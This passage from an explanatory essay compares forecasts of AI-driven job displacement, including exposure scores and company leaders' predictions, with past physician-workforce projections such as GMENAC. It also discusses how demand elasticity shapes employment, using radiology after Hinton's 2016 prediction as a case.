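Employment counts in 2035 will show how accurate the BLS projections were. They will be less useful for judging the effects of AI, because the projections combine those with the effects of other changes, such as online shopping. The BLS also says that a projection is not a forecast, a defence also used for physician projections. It advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of changes than to exact values. Even by that standard, a projection of a steep fall would be clearly wrong if the occupation grew.

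### Predictions by company leaders

The most alarming forecasts come from people who run AI companies. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. When the five years end in May 2030, the unemployment prediction will be easy to check, but the jobs prediction will be harder to judge because it depends on which jobs count as entry-level.

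The word "could" is a bigger problem, because if unemployment is 5 per cent in 2030, Amodei can fairly say that he was describing a risk. Others have dropped the qualification, much as the headline about Australia's missing specialists did. In Klein's version, Amodei says that up to half of these jobs *will* disappear within five years.

Amodei's position has also changed, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained…* (2026). In January 2026 he called AI a general substitute for human labour. In May he suggested that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent could grow to fill people's time and make them ten times as productive, which is compatible with no displacement. In June he argued that significant and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

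Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". The rate was 4.2 per cent in June, and McCrory saw no relative rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, although hiring of young people in those jobs had weakened. His forecast runs to July 2027, almost three years before Amodei's deadline. If unemployment is still near 4 per cent then, he was right, but if it is 6 per cent, people will have to argue about whether AI was the cause.

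Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has made a more specific forecast. In May 2026 Klein quoted his belief that AI would fully automate most white-collar work "within the next 12 to 18 months", or by November 2027 at the latest. This is a forecast about work, and in principle people could keep their jobs while AI did most of what they now do. But the forecast will be wrong if office workers are still doing most of that work themselves in late 2027.

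### Forecasting platforms and economists' doubts

On Metaculus, a platform where people submit numbers or probabilities for defined outcomes, 38 people have predicted by what percentage the number of working doctors in the United States will differ from its 2025 level. Their forecasts can later be compared with a head count.

The forecasters cite an ageing population, regulation, legal liability and the lobbying power of doctors as reasons to expect growth. As reasons to doubt it, they cite pressure to automate expensive care and efforts by the American Medical Association to limit the number of doctors. If the number of employed doctors fell because medical schools had trained fewer of them, that would not be displacement, but the Metaculus number would not distinguish it from displacement.

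In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 per cent agreed, with answers weighted by confidence. The question did not specify how large a rise would count as substantial. The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 economists at about the same time, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Half expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a loss and three a gain.

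In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They wrote that it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and listed large-scale job displacement among the risks. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes one of the organisers, Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR, as saying, "We are driving in the fog". The signatories urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these effects and steer AI towards complementing people.

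The statement gives no employment figure, and its claims are so hedged with "may" and "could" that later events can hardly refute them. Its list of signatories is more informative. Acemoglu signed it despite his low 2024 estimate, and so did Korinek, whose extreme scenario puts unemployment near 12 per cent. They agree that the effects could be large and that their size is not yet known.

### A proposal to score the forecasts

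Lee, of the University of Notre Dame, thinks forecasters could do better. He argues in his paper that machine-learning researchers should treat AI's effect on labour as a core problem. They already study how to make predictions when the process that produced the past data is changing, which is the main difficulty in forecasting that effect.

He proposes jointly modelling AI's abilities, its adoption, the reorganisation of work and the effects on employment. If such a forecast failed, researchers could look for the step that went wrong. AI might have improved more slowly than expected, or firms might not have adopted it, or they might have adopted it and kept their staff. Researchers could also check the adoption forecast years before the long-run effect on employment was known.

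Lee wants forecasters to give ranges that accurately reflect their uncertainty. One technique, conformal prediction, uses a model's past errors to calculate how wide a range must be to contain the outcome a stated share of the time. A similar method could have helped medical planners, since half of the supply ranges that the AAMC checked had missed the actual supply.

The most practical part of the proposal is a set of public competitions in which teams would use the same data to forecast the same outcomes, such as employment in particular occupations. Organisers would score the forecasts as results came in. Lee suggests the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that an occupation will shrink by 2030, and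 another gives 60 per cent. If it shrinks, they score 0.01 and 0.16. If it does not, they score 0.81 and 0.36, because the penalty for a wrong forecast grows with the forecaster's confidence.

Lee also suggests using language models to simulate how workers and firms might respond to conditions that have never existed. Researchers have built a simulation of New York City with 8.4 million artificial residents and compared it with census and labour statistics. But Lee acknowledges that simulated workers may reproduce the language model's quirks instead of the behaviour of real people.

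Lee disagrees with people who think forecasting is pointless because markets will adjust anyway. He argues that firms deciding whether to buy AI, and workers deciding whether to retrain, already rely on forecasts, many of them poor. That is a good reason to want better forecasts, but it does not show that his system would produce them. Private companies own much of the best data on AI use. Machine-learning methods also learn from the past, so they may fail when the future differs from it. Forecasting competitions still seem worth holding, because they would show which methods work without anyone having to agree on that in advance.

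### AI in the physician calculation

The medical planners' basic calculation, care divided by output per doctor, works for any occupation if it also allows for AI:

*people required = (work demanded − work AI does alone) ÷ work per person using AI*

The table below starts from the hypothetical region described earlier, where patients demand 5.8 million visits a year and each doctor provides 2,500. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

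| Assumption | Calculation | Doctors required |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.8 million ÷ 2,500 | 2,320 |
| AI handles 10% of visits alone | 5.22 million ÷ 2,500 | 2,088 |
| Each doctor handles 10% more visits with AI's help | 5.22 million ÷ 2,750 | 1,898 |
| Easier access raises total demand by 25% | 6.525 million ÷ 2,750 | 2,373 |

AI is a new source of supply here, as nurse practitioners were. Exposure scores help estimate how large that supply could become, and adoption determines how much of it patients use. A displacement forecast, however, is about how many people the work will still require, so it belongs with the requirement forecasts that medical planners often got wrong. In this example, with AI, the requirement falls by 422 doctors if demand stays the same and rises by 53 if demand grows by a quarter, though an exposure score would be identical in both cases.

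## Estimates built from fixed lists of tasks

GMENAC based its forecast of a surplus on a list of the diseases doctors treat and the time each one takes. Researchers who score jobs for AI exposure also start by listing the tasks in each job. Cooper called GMENAC's approach the task-and-time method and traced it to studies of factory work in the 1920s. He thought it suited factories, where planners know all the variables, but not medicine, where much about future diseases and treatments is unknowable.

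### GMENAC's calculation for migraine

GMENAC asked a panel in each specialty how much care patients should receive in 1990. Garrison and colleagues use migraine as an example. The neurology panel expected 250 new cases for every 100,000 people and recommended that 75 per cent of those patients see a neurologist. Each would have a first visit of 50 minutes and, on average, four more of 20 minutes. For any one disease, the calculation is

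*doctors required = cases × share who should see the specialist × hours of visits per patient ÷ hours a doctor works in a year*

Seventy-five per cent of 250 is 187.5 patients, and each needs 50 + (4 × 20) = 130 minutes. The total is about 406 hours of a neurologist's time for every 100,000 people, or just over a million hours for a country of 250 million, roughly the US population in 1990. If a neurologist spends 2,000 hours a year with patients (an assumption for this example), the country needs 508 neurologists for new cases of migraine.

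The panel made the same estimates for 56 conditions, treating new and old cases separately. GMENAC's final figure was 8,350 neurologists, 300 fewer than the projected supply. Surgical panels started from operations instead of diseases because they had little data connecting the two.

The requirement moves a long way when a single input changes:

| Change to the migraine estimate | Minutes per patient | Neurologists required |
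|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 508 |
| Follow-up visits last 30 minutes instead of 20 | 170 | 664 |
| Patients have three follow-up visits instead of four | 110 | 430 |
| Half of patients see a neurologist instead of 75% | 130 | 339 |

Ten more minutes per follow-up visit would raise the number of neurologists required by 156, about half of the surplus GMENAC projected for the whole specialty. Garrison and colleagues calculate that the full exercise would take more than 7,200 estimates of this kind, even with only 30 conditions for each of 40 specialties. Random errors in so many estimates would partly cancel out, but if visits grew longer in every specialty, all the requirements would be too low.

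The panels tried to look ahead. GMENAC told them not to plan for an ideal world, and a central panel adjusted some estimates for insurance coverage and for the work of nurses and other clinicians. But they could only account for treatments they could imagine. Critics pointed out that they had not foreseen the increase in caesarean sections, the rise of liver transplants or the use of streptokinase to dissolve blood clots in heart patients. Nobody had yet reported a case of AIDS when GMENAC published its forecast. Each omission may have been small, but there could have been hundreds, and new treatments usually mean more work for doctors.

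### How doctors' work changed

Surveys cited by Cooper show that the number of patient encounters per doctor fell by about 1.2 per cent a year between 1982 and 1999, which compounds to 19 per cent over 17 years. Keeping the total number of encounters constant would have required 23 per cent more doctors by 1999, even without population growth or ageing.

Cooper attributed the fall mainly to longer and more complex visits. Between 1992 and 2001 the average number of diagnoses per visit rose by 13 per cent and the number of drugs mentioned by 18 per cent. Doctors also ordered more tests, gave more counselling and saw twice as many patients for follow-up care or recovery from an acute illness.

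Encounters per doctor would also fall if a growing number of doctors shared the same patients, as in a surplus, or if doctors worked shorter hours. The evidence on diagnoses and drugs supports Cooper's explanation but doesn't show how much of the fall it accounts for. It does show that a visit in 2001 involved more work than one in 1992, so a planner who had counted visits correctly could still have underestimated the work.

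### Nurse practitioners and physician assistants

Doctors' visits became harder partly because nurse practitioners and physician assistants took over the easy ones. According to Cooper, most of these clinicians extended doctors' capacity, though many practised independently. They are medicine's closest precedent for a new substitute for doctors' labour.

Such a substitute can save less of a doctor's time than a planner expects. Suppose, in the migraine example, that a nurse practitioner takes over two of the four follow-up visits. At 20 minutes each, the neurologist saves 40 minutes per patient, and the number of neurologists required falls from 508 to 352. But 20 minutes is an average. If two of the visits are simple and take 10 minutes each, while the other two are difficult and take 30, the clinic will probably give the simple ones to the nurse practitioner. The neurologist then saves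 only 20 minutes per patient, and the number required falls to 430, a drop of only 15 per cent, even though the nurse practitioner has taken half the follow-up visits. The same would happen if AI took the simplest cases of a task and left people the rest.

For a given amount of care, these clinicians must have reduced the number of doctors required. Cooper credited them with partly offsetting the shortages he saw. Nobody can say how many fewer doctors were needed, because the same health system was never observed without these clinicians. The American College of Surgeons complained that GMENAC had little data on how many of them there were or how patients used them.

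Doctors were not displaced, however. The number in work kept rising after 2004, even as the number of nurse practitioners more than doubled. Demand for care was growing, and doctors could move to more difficult work. Cooper expected other clinicians to expand mainly in primary care, eye care and mental health, and noted that most evidence of their quality came from simple cases. A substitute that could also handle difficult cases would leave doctors with less work to move to, so the precedent is reassuring only while AI has similar limits.

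### How researchers build an exposure score

The most influential exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper written largely at OpenAI. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine. The paper's list of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations comes from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in each occupation.

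For each task, they asked whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality of the result. A task received one of three labels:

- **E0**: the model would save little time or make the work worse.
- **E1**: the model could halve the time on its own, through a chatbot such as ChatGPT.
- **E2**: the model could halve the time only with additional software built around it.

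People and an early version of GPT-4 assigned the labels. The people were the researchers themselves and contractors who had experience of reviewing AI output, and few of them knew the occupations from the inside. An occupation's score is then a weighted average:

*exposure = sum of (weight of task × rating of task)*

The weights add up to 1, and tasks that O\*NET calls "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones. In the main version, E0 counts as 0, E1 as 1 and E2 as 0.5.

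Suppose a medical secretary's core tasks are writing letters (E1), booking appointments in the clinic's own system (E2) and greeting patients (E0). The supplemental tasks are summarising complaints (E1) and tidying the waiting room (E0). The score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 8, or 0.5. If E2 tasks count for nothing, it is 0.375, and if they count in full, it is 0.625.

That choice greatly affects the national results. In the main version, 19 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed. By the human ratings, the share was 3 per cent counting only what the model could do unaided, and 49 per cent counting the software in full. Eloundou and colleagues also mention that barbers can come out as fairly exposed when the score ignores how important each task is to the job.

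### What newer scores changed

The 2023 ratings are out of date, but rating the tasks again with newer models did not produce a stable answer. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that Yin and colleagues (2026) applied the same rubric with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 per cent of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the disagreements were largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Those jobs depend heavily on judgement and dealing with people, which a task list describes poorly.

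Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tried to make the ratings more dependable. They gave seven models news and research on what AI could do. Each model had to divide a task into two to five parts and base its label on the part that took most of the time, so that AI's help with a minor step would not make the whole task count as exposed. They also weighted tasks by estimated working time.

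Even so, most of the difference between Mouchel and colleagues' ratings and the 2023 ones came from tasks that need additional software. The version of their index adjusted to match real use of Claude has fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores if these tasks get half weight, but more if they get none. They conclude that no data can settle the right weight, because it represents how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet.

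Anthropic's "observed exposure" measure, published in March 2026, is based on what people already do with AI. It counts a task if the task is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Use that automates the task counts in full, and use that assists a person counts for half. By the 2023 ratings, AI could speed up 94 per cent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was 33 per cent.

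Such measures also have problems. Low use of Claude may only mean that people use a different product. Mouchel and colleagues note that a task listed as unexposed in the 2023 ratings scores zero however much people use Claude for it, so the new measure repeats some of the old one's errors.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink look forward instead, at what AI could learn. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and improves according to how well it scores. This works best when a computer can simulate the task and check the result. The index gives zero to tasks that require a body, and rates the rest from 1 to 10 on eight questions, such as whether someone can verify the answer. The average rating then becomes a score:

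*score = (average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100*

Data entry clerks have the highest score, at 76. Power plant operators write little but monitor systems that are easy to simulate, so they score high on this measure and low on exposure to language models. The opposite is true of musicians and chief executives. When the two researchers repeated the ratings with other models, the occupations ranked almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97. Detailed questions may therefore remove much of the instability that Yin and colleagues found, although agreement between models doesn't make the scores correct.

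Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, come closest to making a forecast. They multiply each task's importance by AI's ability to do it, by how well it fits into a workflow that AI can run alone, and by an assumed rate of adoption. They project that 93.2 per cent of the 236 occupations they studied will face at least moderate displacement risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030.

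Much of that result comes from the assumed adoption rate. Under the formula, adoption in 2030 is about 91 per cent in the Bay Area and 69 per cent in New York. An occupation that scores 0.45 in the Bay Area therefore scores 0.34 in New York, just below the 0.35 threshold for moderate risk, although the work is identical. Judges score high, which is strange because a court needs someone with legal authority to decide a case, however much of the paperwork AI does.

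### The two methods compared

GMENAC's method and the 2023 exposure scores have similar beginnings but different ends:

| Step | GMENAC | Exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| List | Diseases or operations in each specialty | Tasks in each occupation |
| Who judges | Panels dominated by doctors | AI researchers, contractors and GPT-4 |
| Amount of work | Cases expected per 100,000 people | Not estimated |
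| Time | Minutes per visit | Whether AI could halve the time |
| Weight | Total time spent | Core tasks count double |
| Sum | Hours of care | Share of the job that is exposed |
| Conversion into workers | Divide by hours worked per doctor | None |
| Date | 1990 | None |

Turning an exposure score into a number of jobs requires an estimate of how much work people will want done, and the easiest assumption is that this amount will stay the same.

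Suppose workers in an occupation spend 60 per cent of their time on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. They save 30 per cent of their time, not 60. If the amount of work is fixed and employers cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, 100 workers become 70. If staff spend a third of the saved time checking AI's output, 80 remain. If cheaper service also brings in more work, there may be no cuts at all.

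GMENAC's formula rests on the same assumption. Halving the minutes per visit halves the estimated need for doctors, unless a panel also raises the number of visits or cases. In practice, doctors who handed over routine care spent longer with the patients they kept.

Some evidence suggests that employers do not automatically plan to turn saved time into job cuts. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI could do. The employers concluded that AI could automate more white-collar work than they had thought, but did not change their hiring plans to match. Instead, they expected higher productivity, new roles and more training. Employers' plans are weaker evidence than their actions, and may change once the tools are in use.

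Researchers who build exposure scores reply that they measure what is feasible and do not forecast jobs. Eloundou and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them, and they do not predict when people will adopt AI. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink likewise say that their index does not predict net employment. This is a better defence than "it was only a projection", because these researchers, unlike GMENAC with its number of doctors, have not published a number of jobs.

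The defence does not cover Anthropic, which calls observed exposure a measure of "AI displacement risk", or Gupta and Kumar, who label occupations by their risk of displacement. Lund and colleagues also complain that policy research keeps reusing the 2023 scores without the caveats that came with them.

An earlier attempt to list vulnerable jobs shows that jobs can be feasible to displace without being displaced. Anthropic cites the economist Alan Blinder's 2009 estimate that employers could move roughly a quarter of American jobs abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

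### New tasks and inseparable tasks

Task lists go out of date, as GMENAC's did when AIDS appeared. Lund and colleagues report that O\*NET has added, dropped and re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023. It still has no separate category for the data workers whose labour AI systems depend on, so a score built on it misses some of the jobs that AI has created. Gupta and Kumar name 17 emerging kinds of work, mostly in supervising and governing AI. It is harder to estimate how many people this work will employ, and without that number nobody can compare it with the jobs at risk.

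The ratings can change even more than the list. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) divides 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps, such as locating a leak or testing a repair, and compares current exposure scores with a well-known set from 2013 that predicted what computers would automate. In the 2013 scores, physical work with tools was the most exposed kind of work, and planning and design the least. Scores for language models reverse their positions. This change took about ten years, less time than it takes to train many doctors. Part of the reversal reflects differences in what each set of raters counted as automation, but whatever the cause, the 2013 ranking would have been a poor guide for a student choosing a career.

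A weighted average also assumes that each task is independent of the others. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) summarises several reasons to doubt this. One is that the order of tasks matters. Suppose two jobs have the same exposure score, and AI can do three steps in each. If the steps are consecutive, the work may pass through all three without a person, but if they are scattered through the day, someone has to pick up the work after each one.

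Tasks can also depend on each other for quality. In what economists call an O-ring model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one bad step spoils the whole product. If AI takes over some steps, a worker can usefully spend the freed time on the rest. Anthropic reports that Gans and Goldfarb found employment in such jobs might not change until AI had reached every task. Until then, an average score would rise steadily while employment barely changed. Employment could then fall quickly.

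Autor and Thompson (2025) suggest that the effect on workers may also depend on how much expertise the remaining tasks require. Doctors who handed off routine cases to others kept the work that required the most training, which protected them from competition. If AI did the expert part of a job instead, more people could do the rest.

Gupta and Kumar draw the opposite conclusion from the connections between tasks. In an older analysis, a paralegal's job might have seemed safe even if AI could do 80 per cent of the tasks, because someone had to decide what to research first and when to consult a partner. An AI agent that plans its own work can make those decisions too. On this view, connections between tasks protect workers only until AI can handle the whole sequence, and then the job may disappear all at once. Both sides agree that employment need not fall in proportion to the average score.

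Gao and Huang suggest another way a list of occupations could mislead. By their count, about a third of the steps in a typical occupation are general ones, such as reviewing, documenting and following up. If AI mainly did these steps, it could reduce the work in every occupation without eliminating any of them. They present this as a hypothesis, and their count does not measure how long each step takes.

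### Whether the scores predict employment

Exposure scores predict fairly well where people use AI. Ninety-seven per cent of the tasks that Anthropic saw people doing with Claude counted as exposed in the 2023 ratings. In a comparison across countries, Murugan and colleagues found that national exposure predicted the use of AI products from three companies. But the share of white-collar workers explains 91 per cent of the variation in their exposure measure, so that share alone might have predicted use almost as well.

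Within the United States, the relationship is weaker. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines several scores to reduce the effect of errors in each. Across 333 occupations, the combined score has a correlation of 0.28 (1 would be perfect) with the share of workers who said in 2024 that they used AI.

The evidence on jobs is weaker still. Anthropic compared its measure of observed exposure with BLS employment projections. Projected growth to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure, and the 2023 scores on their own showed no relationship. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) finds that usage measures reflect the kinds of people who use each platform. Adjusting a composite measure to match the whole workforce cut its relationship with projected growth by about half. Agreement with a projection is not evidence about actual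 jobs, since the exposure measure and the projection could both be wrong.

Some studies do find that exposed occupations lost jobs. Dominski and Lee (2025), whose work Lund and colleagues summarise, compared the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25, using exposure scores updated as AI improved. An extra 10 points of exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. At that rate, an occupation 50 points more exposed than another would have seen employment fall by at least 28 percentage points more, which is hard to reconcile with the small effects that other researchers find.

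A comparison's start date may explain some of the difference. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* shows that exposed occupations gained jobs in 2020 and 2021, when office workers could stay at home and many others could not. Employment in these occupations appeared to fall after 2022 when all years were included, but the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the pandemic years were left out.

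Frank and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from monthly unemployment insurance records. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and then levelled off. The change followed the rise in interest rates. Once they accounted for interest rates, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost none of the remaining variation.

The best evidence for the scores concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6 to 16 per cent, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Anthropic found a barely statistically significant 14 per cent fall in the rate at which people of that age started jobs in exposed occupations. It found no such fall among older workers. But Frank and colleagues found in LinkedIn profiles that graduates from 2021 onwards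 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT was released.

Combining scores may help. In earlier work, also from 2025, Frank's team found that no single score predicted unemployment risk well, and some ranked occupations in nearly opposite orders. A weighted combination of five scores explained 29.8 per cent of the variation between occupations. But the weights favoured the scores that were most informative about unemployment. A harder test would be to fix the weights in advance and see how well the combination predicts the next few years.

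None of these studies has yet tested the scores against a large displacement. The unemployment records that Frank and colleagues used end in October 2025, before much of the recent improvement in AI agents. Anthropic estimated that its method would miss a relative rise in unemployment smaller than about one percentage point. The scores may do better when AI changes employment more, but so far they have been more useful for predicting who will use AI than who will lose a job.

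## How demand for the work responds

The physician surpluses predicted in the 1980s and 1990s did not appear, mainly because Americans used more of their doctors' time than forecasters had expected. Cooper looked at how much care a country buys as it grows richer, which turned out to be much more than GMENAC's panels had thought patients should have.

### Cooper's chain from income to doctors

Looking back over forty years, Cooper found that each 1 per cent of growth in GDP went with roughly these increases:

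- 1.5 per cent in health spending
- 1.2 per cent in the number of health workers
- 0.75 per cent in the number of doctors

As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and clothing and a larger share on health. The number of doctors grows more slowly than health spending because most of the extra workers are nurses, technicians and support staff.

Health spending follows changes in GDP by three to five years, and health employment moves with spending. The number of doctors changes last, because medical schools and residency programmes take years to expand. A planner who compared GDP and the number of doctors in the same year could miss the relationship.

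Cooper assumed that the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year after allowing for inflation and population growth. The chain implies 1.5 per cent more doctors per person each year, or 35 per cent more after twenty years. A planner who held the use of doctors constant would miss all of that growth. GMENAC's error was about the same size, since by 2004 the United States had 39 per cent more doctors per person than GMENAC's standard. The comparison is rough because the standard was a judgement about need, not a count of the doctors working in 1980.

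According to Cooper, other forecasters who started from economic trends also did well. The BLS's forecasts of jobs for doctors, made eight to ten years ahead, matched what happened up to 2000. In 1988 Schwartz and colleagues correctly concluded that the surplus GMENAC had forecast for 2000 would not appear.

This may be only a correlation. Incomes, medical technology and the number of doctors all rose for decades, and any two things that rise together will correlate. Cooper also compared American states and found that economic differences accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in their supply of doctors, but that may only show that doctors prefer to work where patients can pay.

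Cooper replied that economic growth was "permissive", in that it allowed people to use more care but did not cause them to. He argued that patients want more care than they get and researchers keep inventing more of it, so use rises until it reaches what the economy can afford. Governments and insurers then resist further increases. In 1987, when health care took 11 per cent of GDP, Ginzberg suggested that the limit might be 15 per cent. Health care reached that share in 2004, and Cooper cited a calculation that the country could afford 38 per cent by 2075. This theory is hard to refute, because the only way to find the limit is to see how much the country spends.

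Other critics thought that doctors created the demand themselves, an objection some experts also raised about the missing surpluses. In the 1960s some economists hypothesized that doctors recommend more care until they reach a target income. If so, a country that trains more doctors would use more doctors, whatever its patients need, and the last figure in Cooper's chain would mostly reflect decisions about medical schools.

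Cooper thought doctors induced little extra care, and the timing supports him, since spending rose before the number of doctors did. Some experts fell back on the weaker claim that doctors make extra care possible even if they don't induce it, so limiting the number of doctors would limit spending. Canada cut its medical school places in the 1990s on this reasoning. By 2004, Cooper listed it among the countries short of doctors, and Ontario and British Columbia were planning Canada's first new medical schools in 35 years.

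The chain can't settle this dispute, because its last figure is the number of doctors, which governments and medical schools partly control. Demand may have grown faster than that figure suggests if they held the number down, while patients' own demand grew more slowly if doctors made work for themselves. For a forecast of employment, though, it hardly matters who created the demand.

### Cheaper services and the number of workers

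Cooper's chain describes what happens when people become richer. AI could make people richer too, but it could also make a particular service cheaper. In that case, the effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in purchases when the price falls by 1 per cent.

Economists often measure such changes in logarithms, which turn the planners' division of work by output per worker into a subtraction. If productivity rises by *g*,

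*change in employment = change in output − g*

Suppose that firms pass the whole saving on to customers, so the price also falls by *g*. If demand has elasticity *e*, output rises by *e* × *g*, and

*change in employment = (e − 1) × g*

Employment therefore rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the table below, *g* is 0.3, so each worker produces 35 per cent more and the price falls by 26 per cent.

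| Elasticity | Change in output | Change in employment, in logs | Jobs left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +16% | −0.15 | 86 |
| 1 | +35% | 0 | 100 |
| 1.5 | +57% | +0.15 | 116 |

The technology is identical in all three rows.

The price often falls by less than productivity rises, because labour is only part of the cost. Suppose a radiologist's work accounts for 30 per cent of the price of a scan, and the rest pays for the machine, the building and other staff. The same gain in productivity lowers the price of the scan by only 8 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, patients have 13 per cent more scans, and 84 radiologists can do the work where 100 were needed before. The elasticity would have to be about 3.7 to keep all 100 in work.

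The rule is also harder to apply to medical care because of how people pay for it. An insured patient who pays a flat $30 for a visit pays the same whether it costs the insurer $100 or $200, so lowering the insurer's cost does not encourage the patient to go more often. A shorter wait might, because patients consider their time as well as the price.

Where a government or insurer fixes the fee, a practice that works faster earns the same amount for each service and keeps the savings. Its doctors then have spare time and a financial reason to fill it, so they may create the demand that a lower price would create in other markets. If the payer later cuts the fee, they may have even more reason to create demand.

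A hospital with a capped budget may spend what it saves on more of the same service. Output then rises as much as the price falls, equivalent to an elasticity of 1, and employment doesn't change. Cooper expected something like this in American health care as a whole, because he thought there was so much unmet demand that lower prices would lead to more services. But if the hospital spends the savings on another department, or the government takes them back, the service will need fewer people.

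### What Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016

Radiology, the interpretation of X-rays and other medical images, is the best-known test of these ideas. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* (Smith, 2025) quotes him comparing radiologists to a cartoon coyote that is "already over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down". He thought it completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

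The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic work from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction. Whether the advice was right also depended on how many scans people would want, what else radiologists do and who may legally sign a report, which were all outside his expertise.

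The prediction and the advice also covered different periods. Radiologists in the United States train for ten or eleven years after college, according to The New Republic. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would start practising in 2026 or 2027 and might still be working in 2060. The advice has been wrong so far, but nobody can yet judge it over a whole career.

### Radiology from 2016 to 2026

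Americans kept having more scans. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study in which caseloads rose by roughly 31 per cent from 2018 to early 2024, or almost 5 per cent a year. The busiest quarter of radiologists were reading about 31 per cent more scans than in 2018 and working nearly 20 per cent more shifts.

The number of radiologists grew too, but more slowly. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports an increase of 17.3 per cent from 2014 to 2023. *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, in Radiology Business, reports 38,306 radiologists in 2022, about 12 per cent more than in 2010, but the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Residency programmes did not follow Hinton's advice and had 1,449 radiology places in 2025, a third more than in 2010.

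Patients and their doctors also waited longer for results. The time from scan to report rose by 33.4 per cent in 2024, with increases of 49.1 per cent for ultrasound and 4.5 per cent for MRI (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). According to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*, the researchers thought radiologists might be working at or near maximum capacity.

Radiologists' average income reached $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so the real increase was nearer 10 per cent. A later survey, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, put average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports 7,469 open radiology job postings in May 2026, or about one for every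 five radiologists, though some employers may advertise the same job more than once. Of these postings, 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

Some of those vacancies come from departures rather than growing demand. ACR found that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022. In a workforce of 38,000, that increase means about 530 more departures a year.

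Meanwhile, AI tools multiplied, and by early 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had cleared about 1,400 devices that use AI. Roughly three-quarters were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. But AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* reports that only about half of American radiologists use AI at all.

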